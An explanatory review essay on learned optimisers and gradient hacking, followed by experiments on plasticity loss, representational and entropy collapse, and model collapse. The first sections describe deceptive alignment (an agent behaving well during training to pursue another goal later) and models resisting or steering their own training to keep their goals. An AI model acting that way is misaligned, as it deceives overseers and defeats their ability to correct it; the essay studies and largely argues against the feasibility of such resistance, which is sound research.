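Discussion of unwanted processes in trained AI models began with a broader idea. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an encyclopaedia entry from about 2016, starts from natural selection, which favours DNA that reproduces. Natural selection also produced human brains, which pursue goals of their own that no longer reliably match reproduction. The entry uses "daemon" for any optimiser that arises in this way from another process of optimisation. It gives four conditions, any one of which would prevent the problem:

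- the optimisation is too weak to create a daemon;
- the range of possible solutions is too restricted to include one;
- the AI that does the optimising understands daemons well enough to avoid creating them;
- every sub-agent that the AI creates shares all its goals and safety properties.

According to Arbital, the first condition seemed to hold for all AI systems of the time. Its example of the second is a three-layer network without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons, which would probably be too limited. Modern language models do not easily meet either condition, because developers optimise very flexible networks very heavily. The other two conditions apply to an AI that designs other systems, whereas gradient descent is a calculation with no understanding of what it produces.

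Small size could be another condition. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether minimal circuits, the smallest ones that do a given task, are free of daemons. A minimal circuit can't contain a parasitic sub-process whose removal leaves performance unchanged, because removing it would give a smaller circuit that does the same task. This doesn't rule out a minimal circuit that is a daemon as a whole. Gradient descent also doesn't search for the smallest circuit, so a trained network can contain parts that the task does not require.

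Wentworth (2020), in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, describes how selection could arise within the search itself. A ball rolls down a hilly surface, as gradient descent moves down the loss. When ridges beside its path push it in different directions, the ball ends up following one of them. Over a long descent, it tends to run alongside ridges that steer it effectively, until high walls confine it to a path that hardly descends. Wentworth calls these walls demons and sees the same pattern in companies, where managers may favour projects that make them look good and then change how the company evaluates projects.

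A commenter asked how a demon differs from a local minimum, a low point where gradient descent gets stuck. Wentworth replied that demons involve competition between ridges, which requires a surface where a ridge that steers the ball now tends to keep steering it. Wentworth did not know which measurable properties of a surface would produce this. Another commenter pointed out that a computer program can return to an earlier checkpoint or restart from a random point, so it need not stay trapped. The training loss would also stop falling, which would warn developers. Even if such a trap occurred, it would be a feature of the route that training takes and need not correspond to any separable computation in the model.

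### Why a mesa-optimiser is usually the whole model

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) wanted to replace the term "daemon", which they considered misleading and too suggestive of a person. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. If gradient descent produces a network that does this, the network is called a mesa-optimiser and its objective is called the mesa-objective.

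The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that searches for routes to red things gets the same reward as one that searches for routes to doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that searches for red things would skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

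Hubinger and colleagues warn that "mesa-optimiser" does not mean a subsystem or an agent inside the network. Gradient descent produces a search process because searching helps the model do its task. Without its search, the maze agent could not find red doors, and its training loss would rise. The search is therefore not a parasitic sub-process, even though it pursues the wrong goal.

A network could still contain several parts with goals of their own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of an agent that builds houses and delegates the stairs to a subsystem. The subsystem simplifies the problem only if it has its own goal, but it should value stairs only as parts of houses. *Selection processes for subagents*, which its author describes as rough thoughts, lists five pressures that might favour such parts. For instance, an animal that may have to fight or flee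 at short notice could prepare both plans in parallel, and a network that has to predict the behaviour of groups might contain a model of each member. The other three pressures are a bias towards small circuits, goals that vary independently, and the benefits of having one part check another.

These arguments explain why training might favour agent-like sub-processes, but only those that improve performance. A sub-process could become parasitic if it outlived its usefulness. Hubinger and colleagues expect gradient descent to develop simple, self-sufficient sub-processes first, because one that depends on others brings no benefit until those others exist. A later and better sub-process could then make an early one unnecessary. Whether the early one survived would depend on how much pressure training still put on it.

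### The comparison with selfish genes

Some genes are parasites of this kind. Normally, each of an animal's two variants of a gene gets into half of its egg or sperm cells, but some variants get into more. Suppose one gets into 90% of the cells but reduces the animal's number of offspring by 20%. It then passes on 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72 copies for every 0.5 that an ordinary variant would, so it spreads while rare, even though it harms every animal that carries it. Wentworth uses such genes as examples of demons, including one that skews births towards males until the species dies out. A commenter objected that selection should increasingly oppose such a gene as males become more common, but participants in the discussion found that it can still spread if it is on the Y chromosome.

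The comparison with selfish genes fails for ordinary gradient descent because parameters do not reproduce. A selfish gene benefits from a gap between how well the animal does and how many copies of the gene it passes on. No such gap exists for a parameter, because gradient descent calculates the parameter's effect on the loss and changes it accordingly, with no random inheritance step that the parameter could bias.

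A closer match would be a system whose parts can affect the criterion that determines whether they survive. A commenter on Wentworth's essay describes one such case in EURISKO, an early AI program that invented its own problem-solving rules. One rule listed itself as the creator of other useful rules and so received credit for them. EURISKO did not use gradient descent, but the case suggests that, to prevent parasites, no part of a model should be able to affect how training assigns credit to it.

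Arbital's example of human brains differs from the selfish gene comparison because a brain that pursues its own goals corresponds to a whole model with a mesa-objective, while a selfish gene corresponds to a part that exploits the rest. Hubinger and colleagues also compare models to human brains, but they call this only "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to withstand close scrutiny.

Taylor suggests a parallel between daemons and cancer in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (2017). Cancer can take over a whale, but the whale then cannot gather food, so any organism that competes successfully must spend some of its resources on suppressing cancer. By the same reasoning, an efficient AI agent would suppress its own daemons. However, evolution could develop defences against cancer because cancer had already killed many animals. Gradient descent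 would develop a defence only if doing so lowered the training loss, and a defence against a parasite that does no harm during training would not lower it.

### Gradient hacking

Gradient hacking is a more active way an unwanted process might survive. Hubinger (2019), in *Gradient hacking*, introduced the term for cases where a deceptively aligned mesa-optimiser deliberately acts to make gradient descent change it in a particular direction. A deceptively aligned model performs well in training only as a means to a different goal.

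Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment with an agent that runs through a small grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is corner B. Only the first two runs are training, and any visit to B during training changes its goal to A. The agent therefore reaches B three times if it goes to A in both training runs and then switches, but only once if it goes to B on the first run.

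This strategy benefits an agent only if its goal extends beyond the next parameter update, it has some model of the objective that training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the information a model gets about its training objective, but doubt that this is feasible for advanced systems. A model might also infer the objective from the kind of tasks it receives.

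Gradient hacking goes further than performing well, because the model would have to influence the updates themselves. If the training data are fixed, the loss is a fixed function of the parameters, and nothing the network computes can alter it. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, therefore argues that the usual picture of an agent inside a larger network deliberately reshaping the loss is confused. The only question is where on that fixed function gradient descent ends up.

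### The case that gradient hacking is extremely difficult

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that under ideal gradient descent, a gradient hacker probably could not form or last for long. The argument, published by an AI safety company, covers supervised learning on data that the model does not influence, and relies on five properties of gradient descent:

1. It updates every parameter at once, according to that parameter's own effect on the loss. No part of a process can shield another part.
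2. It moves in the direction of steepest descent. A harmful part cannot survive by coming in a package with a helpful one.
3. Each update depends on the current gradient alone. A process gets no credit for lowering the loss earlier, or for the prospect of lowering it later.
4. It uses only first derivatives, which give the effect of each parameter with the others held fixed. It therefore does not avoid changes that would cause a failure in combination.
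5. The gradient describes infinitesimally small changes, so a steep rise in the loss a short distance away does not affect it.

Common optimisers often keep running averages of past gradients, so the third property does not strictly hold for them. But each gradient still measures an effect on the loss at a single moment, so the averages do not reinforce a process for improvements it might bring later.

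Conjecture contrasts gradient descent with genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a network and keep those that lower the loss overall. Suppose a change lowers the loss by 0.3 through a useful part and raises it by 0.1 through a harmful one. A genetic algorithm keeps both parts because the total loss falls. Gradient descent would strengthen the useful part and weaken the harmful one in the same step.

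A very small network is enough to check these claims. Let its output be

y = h + g·c

where h is the useful part, g is the strength of an unwanted process, and c is how active that process is on the current input. The target is 1 and h = 1, so the useful part alone would give the right answer. With c = 1 and g = 0.5, the output is 1.5 and the squared loss is 0.25. The derivative of the loss with respect to g is 2(y − 1)c = 1, so a learning rate of 0.1 reduces g to 0.4. If h and c stay fixed, every step shrinks g by 20%, and after 20 steps it is below 0.006.

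If c could also change, the first step would reduce it from 1 to 0.95, so training would weaken the process and its activation together, as the first property implies.

But the pressure on g comes from the error in the output, and other parts of the network can correct that error too. If h trains along with g, both have the same gradient, so both decrease by the same amount until the output is right. They stop at h = 0.75 and g = 0.25. The table compares this set-up with three others. All four start from g = 0.5 and h = 1, with c = 1 unless stated.

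| Set-up | g after 100 steps | Training loss | Training loss with g removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only g trains | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g and h train | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient on g, h fixed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Process inactive on all training inputs (c = 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When both parts train, g survives, but only because the network now depends on it. Removing g would raise the loss, so it is not a parasite. The process must also have the same effect on every input for g to survive. If c is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, h cannot compensate, and g again shrinks by 20% a step.

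A stop-gradient on g removes the pressure entirely. If h is also fixed, g meets all three conditions for a parasitic sub-process: an investigator can remove it, removing it does not raise the loss, and training never changes it. However, g would be easy to notice because it keeps the training loss at 0.25. The inactive process also meets the conditions, but it does not affect the training loss.

### Processes that training never activates

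If a process is inactive on all training inputs, the derivative 2(y − 1)c is zero whatever the value of g, so only forces other than the loss can act directly on g. Conjecture's argument does not apply to this case because it is about processes that make the output worse during training.

Weight decay is one such force. Suppose it adds 0.01·g to the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step then shrinks g by 0.1%, and g halves about every 700 steps. If it adds only 0.0001·g, halving takes about 69,000 steps. Weight decay could therefore remove an inactive process, but only if it is strong enough and training lasts long enough. It is much less effective against a process that shares its parameters with useful computation, because the gradient of the loss then counteracts the decay.

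Broader training data would also help by activating the process, so that the loss can act on it. Suppose the process is active on one example in a million, and each step uses one example. Three or four such examples are enough to halve g, but encountering that many takes more than three million steps on average. Hopfield unlearning has a similar limit, because it weakens only the states that random starts reach.

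Gradient descent does not build a process that has no effect on the training loss, because there is no gradient towards building it. An inactive process could instead be a remnant of something that was once useful, a side effect of parameters that serve other functions, or a backdoor that experimenters planted deliberately. Once it exists, there is no gradient to maintain it. Movement among equally good solutions can change a network's response to an unused input, and it could also disable an inactive process or change what it does.

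### Whether a model could deter changes to itself

Hubinger (2019) proposed a way for a model to keep its current goal under gradient descent. If the model's performance depended on keeping that goal, any change to the goal would raise the loss, so gradient descent would not make the change. Ideally, the model would never have to perform badly.

Ngo (2021) argues in *Thoughts on gradient hacking* that a model could not steer its training through a purely hypothetical failure. If the model would fail only beyond some sharp threshold, the gradient does not reflect this before the threshold. Training therefore crosses it, the model fails, and the next update pushes the model back. To affect training steadily, the model would have to perform slightly worse with every unwanted change. Gradient descent would then act against whatever causes the poor performance.

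Suppose increasing some trait x improves performance, but the model resists by making errors of size kx², so the loss is −x + kx². If k were fixed at 1, x would settle at 0.5, where the loss is lowest. But gradient descent also reduces k, because the derivative of the loss with respect to k is x², or 0.25 at that point. As k falls, the best value of x rises, and the resistance gradually disappears.

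In a reply that Ngo quotes, Hubinger says the more worrying case is a deceptive model whose training loss is already almost perfect. In the formula, increasing x then no longer improves performance, so the loss is just kx². It is lowest at x = 0, where the resistance adds nothing to the loss and the derivative with respect to k is zero. If random updates move x away from zero, gradient descent moves it back. A model could therefore resist random drift with a much smaller increase in loss than it would need to resist changes that improve its performance.

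Ngo doubts that near-perfect loss matters much in practice, since advanced models will face tasks too complex to do perfectly and developers can keep making the tasks harder. This suggests one preventive condition, continued training on tasks the model has not mastered. Ngo also thinks gradient hacking would be harder to start if a model's memory and environment were completely reset after every episode, because earlier versions could not influence later ones. Ngo still considers it possible, because an intelligent and determined agent might make it difficult for training to weaken its commitment.

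Attempts to settle the question by building an example have failed. Participants in the discussion behind EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* tried to build one by hand and found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. Conjecture's essay also describes failed attempts to build small examples, and acknowledges that a lack of creativity could be the reason. These failures are evidence against simple mechanisms, but weaker evidence about a highly capable model, because Hubinger's original idea assumes a model that understands its own training.

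### Gaps between ideal and practical training

Conjecture concedes that real training departs from ideal gradient descent in several ways. Each departure could allow an unwanted process to survive, and each suggests a condition that would make this less likely.

Developers usually clip gradients, limiting the size of each update to keep training stable. With a limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, no parameter can move by more than 0.1 per step, so one that starts at 100 needs at least 1,000 steps to reach zero. Clipping therefore delays the removal of an unwanted process but does not prevent it. Developers can record which gradients they clip, and Conjecture suggests treating repeated clipping of the same parameters as a warning sign.

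A second gap comes from averaging the gradient over a small batch of examples. If a process raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others, the effects on its parameters could cancel out. Conjecture considers this the hardest of the gaps to detect. Random batches should limit this cancellation, because it will not last if it depends on particular examples appearing together. If the effects cancel over the whole dataset, small changes to the process do not affect the average loss, so the training objective creates no immediate pressure to remove it. Developers would then need to look at losses on individual examples.

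Progress is also slow where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose the process in the small network is barely active in training, with c = 0.01. Each step then shrinks g by only 0.002%, and halving it takes about 35,000 steps. Yet if c rises to 1 on some new input, the process has its full effect. Optimisers that account for curvature can correct for this. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, would remove g in a single step. Conjecture concludes that better optimisers make models safer as well as more capable. The correction does not work for completely inactive processes, because both the gradient and the curvature are zero.

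Stop-gradients and other points that block the gradient are part of a network's design, so developers know in advance where they are. Every parameter should receive updates by some route, which a stop-gradient does not necessarily prevent. In SimSiam, for example, a stop-gradient blocks updates through one view of an image, but the encoder still receives them through the other. Gradient routing, an experimental technique, controls the routes that updates take in order to confine a capability to one part of a network.

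The last gap arises when a model influences its own future training data, as it does in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the better one with probability p. With the standard method, the average update towards that answer is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.001, because training can reward only answers that the model gives. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the better answer themselves, and the corresponding factor is 1 − p, which is 0.999 at p = 0.001. The condition for closing this gap is therefore that developers, rather than the model, determine at least some of the examples. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation* (2026) argues from evidence on tamper resistance that current models could not easily resist supervised fine-tuning, while a commenter considers reinforcement learning more vulnerable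 to such resistance.

In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger proposes that developers inspect a model's internal computation throughout training, so that they can catch deception before the model influences many updates. This remedy does not depend on closing every gap, but the inspection tools would have to recognise deception as soon as it appears and be efficient enough to use repeatedly.

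## Experiments: loss of variety and plasticity during training

The zero gradient that could protect an inactive process can also disable a useful part of a network. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every example stops learning, so the network has one fewer working unit. Experiments in continual learning, where a network keeps training as its task changes, suggest that these losses can accumulate until the network learns new tasks poorly.

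### Thousands of tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built a long series of tasks from ImageNet. In each task, a small network trained on 1,200 images to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. They tested it on 200 other images of the same classes, then moved on to a new pair. The tasks do not get harder, and each test covers only the current pair, so a falling score means the network has become worse at learning, not that it has forgotten old tasks.

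Accuracy on early tasks reached 88%. By the 2,000th task, the network did little or no better than a linear network, whatever the learning rate. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% to 77%.

They also trained an 18-layer network on five classes of CIFAR-100 and added five more at a time until it was training on all 100. Training included the old classes throughout, so that forgetting would not affect the result. For comparison, they trained a new network from scratch at every stage. The incrementally trained network did better at first, but it began to lose plasticity after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

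In reinforcement learning, the training data depend on the model's behaviour, so they can change even when the task does not. A simulated ant-like robot learning to walk with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, and most of the network's units were dormant.

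### Continual backpropagation

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, combines gradient descent with the occasional replacement of little-used units:

1. Score each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps.
2. Pick the unit with the lowest score, leaving out any that are too new to judge.
3. Give it new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero so that it does not disturb what the network has learned.

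Continual backpropagation rarely replaces units. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512. This removed the loss of plasticity completely, and the final accuracy on all 100 classes was 76.1%. On the ImageNet tasks, it did better than every other method tested. The walking robot also kept improving, but there the method was combined with slight weight decay, because without the decay the results depended heavily on the settings.

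Continual backpropagation should eventually replace an unwanted process that has its own units and is inactive on all training data, because those units would score zero. Dohare and colleagues did not test this. The method would not work for a process that shares its units with useful computation.

"Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning" concludes that lasting plasticity requires a random component that gradient descent lacks, but its results are less clear. Weight decay adds no randomness, yet a network trained with it kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. In an experiment with handwritten digits, weight decay only slowed the decline. Whether a network needs added randomness therefore seems to depend on the problem.

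The networks were also small by current standards, and the ImageNet images were only 32 by 32 pixels. Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. They also say that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, so the results do not show that a language model loses plasticity after a few rounds of fine-tuning.

### Which internal change does the damage

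The experiment with handwritten digits used 800 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels shuffled differently. As the network's accuracy declined, its weights grew, its effective rank fell, and up to a quarter of its units died, meaning that they output zero for all 2,000 images in a sample.

Each change could plausibly make learning harder. Dead units do not learn, large weights often accompany slow learning, and a low effective rank means many units duplicate one another. Dohare and colleagues compared several existing methods on the same tasks. Shrink and Perturb reduces all weights slightly at each step and adds a little random noise. Adam is a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The table compares each method with ordinary gradient descent.

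| Method | Weights | Dead units | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Stopped growing | Kept increasing | Lower | Smaller |
| Shrink and Perturb | Stopped growing | Fewer | Lower | Almost none |
| Dropout | Similar | Similar | Similar | Greater |
| Adam | Similar | About 60% | Much lower | Much greater |

Shrink and Perturb almost eliminated loss of plasticity, even though its networks had a lower effective rank than those trained with ordinary gradient descent. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause the loss. Dropout made the loss worse without much change in any of the three measures, so there must be at least one other cause. Continual backpropagation revives units, raises the rank and limits the weights at the same time, so its results can't show which of these changes preserves plasticity.

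The evidence of a causal mechanism is stronger for networks that have already collapsed. PPO limits how much an update can change the probability of an action in each state it trains on. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) shows in a simple setting that this limit fails when the network's representations of different states have collapsed onto the same direction.

For example, suppose the representation h of a state is a single number, and the probability of some action is 1/(1 + e^(−wh)), where w is a trainable weight. At w = 0 the probability is 0.5 in every state, and a limit of 20% allows it to rise to 0.6. State A has h = 1, state B has h = 0.25, and the action earned a high reward in both. Examples from A stop having an effect once w reaches 0.41. Examples from B continue to raise w until it reaches 1.62, which raises the probability in A to 0.84, an increase of 67%. If the two representations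 were vectors at right angles, updates for B would not affect A.

Collapse can therefore make PPO's updates much larger than intended. *No Representation, No Trust* reports that representations deteriorate gradually before they collapse, but it claims a causal link mainly around the time of collapse. This mechanism may have contributed to the failure of the walking robot, which also trained with PPO, but it cannot explain the image-classification results.

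### One model for eight games

Pu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the transformer whose score on Seaquest collapsed while it learned eight Atari games at once. As effective rank fell and the number of dormant neurons jumped, the model's internal representations of the game grew greatly. They suspected that easy games were dominating the shared parameters. Two games conflict if their gradients point in opposing directions, because an update that helps one then harms the other.

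Telling the model which game it was playing sped up learning on easy games but did not prevent the collapse, and changing the image encoder had little effect. A method that reweights conflicting gradients gave inconsistent results and made each training step about 40% slower. Forcing the representations to a fixed scale did prevent the collapse, but final scores were lower than they could have been. This suggests that the growth in their scale contributed to the collapse, and that preventing collapse is not enough for good performance.

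The most effective change was a mixture of experts. It replaces each feed-forward layer with several parallel networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only some of them. Here, each input used one of eight experts, plus a ninth that all inputs shared. With this design, dormant neurons stayed rare and the scale of the representations remained stable.

Pu and colleagues support this with a theorem that gives an upper bound on the conflict between games. Early in training, when the router assigns games to experts at random, the bound is roughly the maximum conflict within any expert times the chance that at least two games are sent to the same expert. With two games and eight experts, that chance is 1 in 8. With eight games and eight experts, it is 99.8%, so the theorem guarantees almost no benefit at that stage. The bound becomes useful only once the router has learned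 to send different games to different experts.

On a larger set of 26 games, the new model had a mean score of 0.39, where 1 is human performance. The old design scored 0.31 when one model learned all the games and 0.38 with a separate model for each. The median was 0.16 for both shared models. The new model also used a different encoder and normalised representations differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts.

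### Collapse in fine-tuning

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, defined collapse as the loss of generally useful representations when a pretrained model learns one specific task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then froze its representations and trained linear probes on them for six other language tasks. This measured how useful the representations were, rather than their effective rank. The probes performed worse after ordinary fine-tuning than after any of the alternatives tested.

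Their remedy, R3F, adds a small amount of random noise z to the input and penalises any change in the output:

task loss + λ · [KL(p(x) ‖ p(x+z)) + KL(p(x+z) ‖ p(x))]

where p(x) is the model's output distribution for input x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A variant, R4F, also limits how strongly the final layer can amplify changes. R3F needs about a third more computation than ordinary fine-tuning.

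The gains varied widely. On a test of language understanding in 15 languages, R4F raised a model's average accuracy from 80.9% to 81.4%. R3F raised summarisation scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, from 24.2 to 30.3 on Reddit posts but only from 44.2 to 44.4 on news articles.

Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute these gains to reduced collapse, but the experiments do not establish this. R3F improved both probe and task scores, but a model less sensitive to noise could score better for other reasons. The penalty alone also does not rule out collapse. A model that gave the same output for every input would have zero penalty, so only the task loss prevents such collapse.

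### Softmax temperature and rank

In ordinary supervised training, the softmax temperature can strongly affect the rank of a network's representations. A classifier applies softmax to its class scores, called logits, to get probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 before applying softmax makes the probabilities more even. With logits of 2 and 0, for example, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, but 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 10.

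Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, trained image classifiers at high temperatures. A network needs much larger logits to become confident at a high temperature. They found that networks produce these logits mainly by lining up the strongest directions of successive layers, so that each layer amplifies the output of the one before. A few directions soon dominate because the amplification compounds. For example, if eight layers each multiply one direction by 1.5 and another by 1.1, the first ends up about 12 times as strong as the second.

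The collapse then limits further learning. The gradient for a layer's weights cannot have a higher rank than the representations entering that layer, so training can change the weights in only a few directions at a time. This may explain why a network with collapsed representations has difficulty recovering.

The table shows some of the results. Rank is the number of the logits' singular values that exceed a threshold. Transfer loss is how much worse the last layer's representations are than the best layer's for classifying images from a different dataset. The high-temperature networks began training with unusually small logits, which has the same effect as a high temperature.

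| Network and training data | Rank, ordinary | Rank, high temperature | Transfer loss, ordinary | Transfer loss, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 classes | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| ResNet-34, 100 classes | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 classes | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |
| VGG-19, 100 classes | 73 | 45 | 58% | 53% |

The comparison shows that temperature affects both rank and transfer, but it does not show that lower rank harms transfer. With 10 classes, transfer got worse while the rank stayed at 9. In VGG-19, an older design whose logits start out small, the rank fell and transfer slightly improved.

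The networks classified well despite their low rank. Masarczyk and colleagues prove that logits of rank 2 can be enough for any number of classes. For example, 100 classes can be spaced evenly around a circle, with each image's representation pointing towards its own class. Neighbouring classes are only 3.6 degrees apart, and their logits differ by about 0.2% of the largest one, so confident answers need logits in the thousands.

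High temperature also helped a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 detect images from outside its training data. When it correctly accepted 95% of familiar images, it mistook 56% of unfamiliar ones for familiar, compared with 73% after ordinary training. A developer can therefore choose a temperature according to which ability matters more. The experiments covered only image classification, so they do not show how temperature affects a language model's representations.

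### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

A language model can also lose variety in its answers. The entropy of its answer probabilities measures this variety, and it is zero if the model always gives the same answer. Entropy collapse is a sharp fall in this entropy during reinforcement learning.

Loss of variety in answers is different from loss of variety in representations. A model that always gives the same correct answer to each of 100 questions has zero entropy on every question, but its representations must still distinguish the questions. A model with a constant representation could instead give every answer the same probability, which is the highest possible entropy. The classifiers in *Unpacking Softmax* are an intermediate case, because their low-rank logits produced full-rank probabilities.

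Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy usually fell sharply early in training, and that performance levelled off as it ran out. They fitted the relation

R = −a·e^H + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the training runs. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a when entropy reaches zero. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, for instance, performance is 0.47 at an entropy of 0.5 nats and can never exceed 0.60. At an entropy of 0.05, only 0.01 of improvement remains.

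Whether an update lowers entropy depends on which answers it reinforces. Suppose a model chooses between two answers. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.9, entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.33 nats. If it raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.3, entropy increases from 0.50 to 0.61 nats. Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance between how likely a token already is and how much it gains from the update. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, as they found it was through most of training.

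The two proposed remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act on the small share of tokens that contribute most to this covariance. Clip-Cov blocks the updates from some of these tokens, while KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities. KL-Cov raised average scores by about 2 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter model and about 6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with the same reinforcement learning method without either remedy.

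These improvements are evidence that low entropy was limiting performance, since the remedies were designed to preserve entropy. They also show the limits of the fitted relation, which describes runs without such measures. If a different training method can exceed the predicted maximum, that maximum is a limit of the original method rather than the model. Low entropy also does not mean that the network has lost plasticity. Reinforcement learning stalls because the model no longer tries alternatives, but supervised fine-tuning could still train it on better answers.

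### Whether falling rank is a reliable warning

Measuring effective rank takes little compute and no labelled data, so developers might use it to check whether further training is damaging a model. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on instructions and example answers. Wang trained the model in several ways, three times each, and measured its loss on held-out text. One version used a learning rate 15 times too high, another repeated the same eight examples for the whole run, and a third used only one type of question.

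The table gives the averages after 1,000 steps, including effective rank under both the original and the squared formula. Wang subtracted the average representation before applying either formula.

| Training | Held-out loss | Effective rank, original formula | Effective rank, squared formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.53 | 813 | 175 |
| Learning rate too high | 3.15 | Lower | 183 (within noise) |
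| Eight examples repeated | 4.43 | 878 | 329 |
| One type of question | 2.59 | 816 | 179 |

The model trained on eight examples was the most damaged, with a held-out loss 75% higher than normal, but it also had the highest effective rank by both formulas. Its representations spread out instead of collapsing. The strongest direction's share of total variance fell from about 13% to 9%, and weaker directions gained. A developer who watched only for falling rank would therefore have judged this model the healthiest.

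Details of the calculation can also change the result. In the middle layer of the undamaged model, one direction accounts for 99.5% of the variance, so the squared formula gives an effective rank of 1.06 out of 1,024. The original formula gives about 121. Rescaling each token's representation to the same length raises these figures to 309 and 782. In a second set of three runs, with a high learning rate, the rank fell in all three when Wang first subtracted the average representation, but rose in two of them without that step.

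Wang then tested whether a better alarm could detect damage early. The alarm tracked five measures of the representations and responded to unusual rises or falls. Each test began with 300 steps of normal training, then copies of the model continued either normally or in one of three harmful ways. Wang set the thresholds using normal runs from two starting points and tested the alarm on a third, rotating which one was held out.

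The alarm detected the damage in all nine harmful runs, within 10 to 60 steps. But a simple threshold on held-out loss detected it at least as early in eight of them, and in the ninth the alarm was only 10 steps earlier. The alarm also went off in all three normal runs held out for testing, whereas the loss threshold gave no false alarms. The direction of change in effective rank helped identify the kind of damage, because effective rank rose first with repeated examples and fell first in the other two cases.

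One of the harmful runs trained the model on mathematics problems. Its loss on new problems of that kind fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while its loss on the original instructions rose from 2.58 to 2.98. The alarm correctly detected a change, but a developer could not use it to judge whether the improvement in mathematics justified the decline on the original instructions.

These results come from one small model, and the rise in rank with damage depends on one rather extreme kind of training. Wang measured damage to what the model could already do, whereas Dohare and colleagues measured the ability to learn something new. A model could lose one without the other, so Wang's results do not contradict the finding that plasticity and effective rank often fall together. However, they rule out falling rank as a general test of damage, and the Shrink and Perturb results show that a network with low rank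 can still learn well. To find out whether a model can still learn, a developer would have to train it on a new task and compare it with a freshly trained network, as in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

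## Experiments: models trained on the output of earlier models

In model collapse, each model in a series trains on text or images that an earlier one generated, and the training data gradually narrow. This differs from entropy collapse, which happens within a single model. Xie and Hu also distinguish model collapse from the transfer of traits through generated data, which need not make the next model worse. The most damaged model in Wang's tests had trained on only eight examples.

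### How sampling error accumulates

Suppose one sentence in a dataset of a million states a fact that appears nowhere else. If a model learns the dataset perfectly and generates a million new sentences, the chance that none of them states the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on the new sentences, it cannot recover a missing fact. Common facts last longer, but their frequencies also rise or fall by chance. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeating this process always leaves a single outcome, and that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

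A bell curve shows how fast variety can disappear. Fitting one by maximum likelihood means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted mean is the samples' average, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from it. Samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so with n samples the fitted variance is too small, on average by a factor of (n−1)/n. If each generation draws n new samples from the last fitted curve, the factor applies every time:

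expected variance after t generations = ((n−1)/n)^t × original variance

With 100 samples per generation, expected variance falls by 1% each generation, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 generations. Most runs retain less than this, with a median of about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average.

Dividing by n−1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate and keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Its random rises and falls multiply, so a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. The mean also drifts randomly, because each generation starts from the previous estimate.

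Shumailov and colleagues describe two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be unable to represent its data exactly, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, and training may not find the best fit.

### The 2024 experiment in *Nature*

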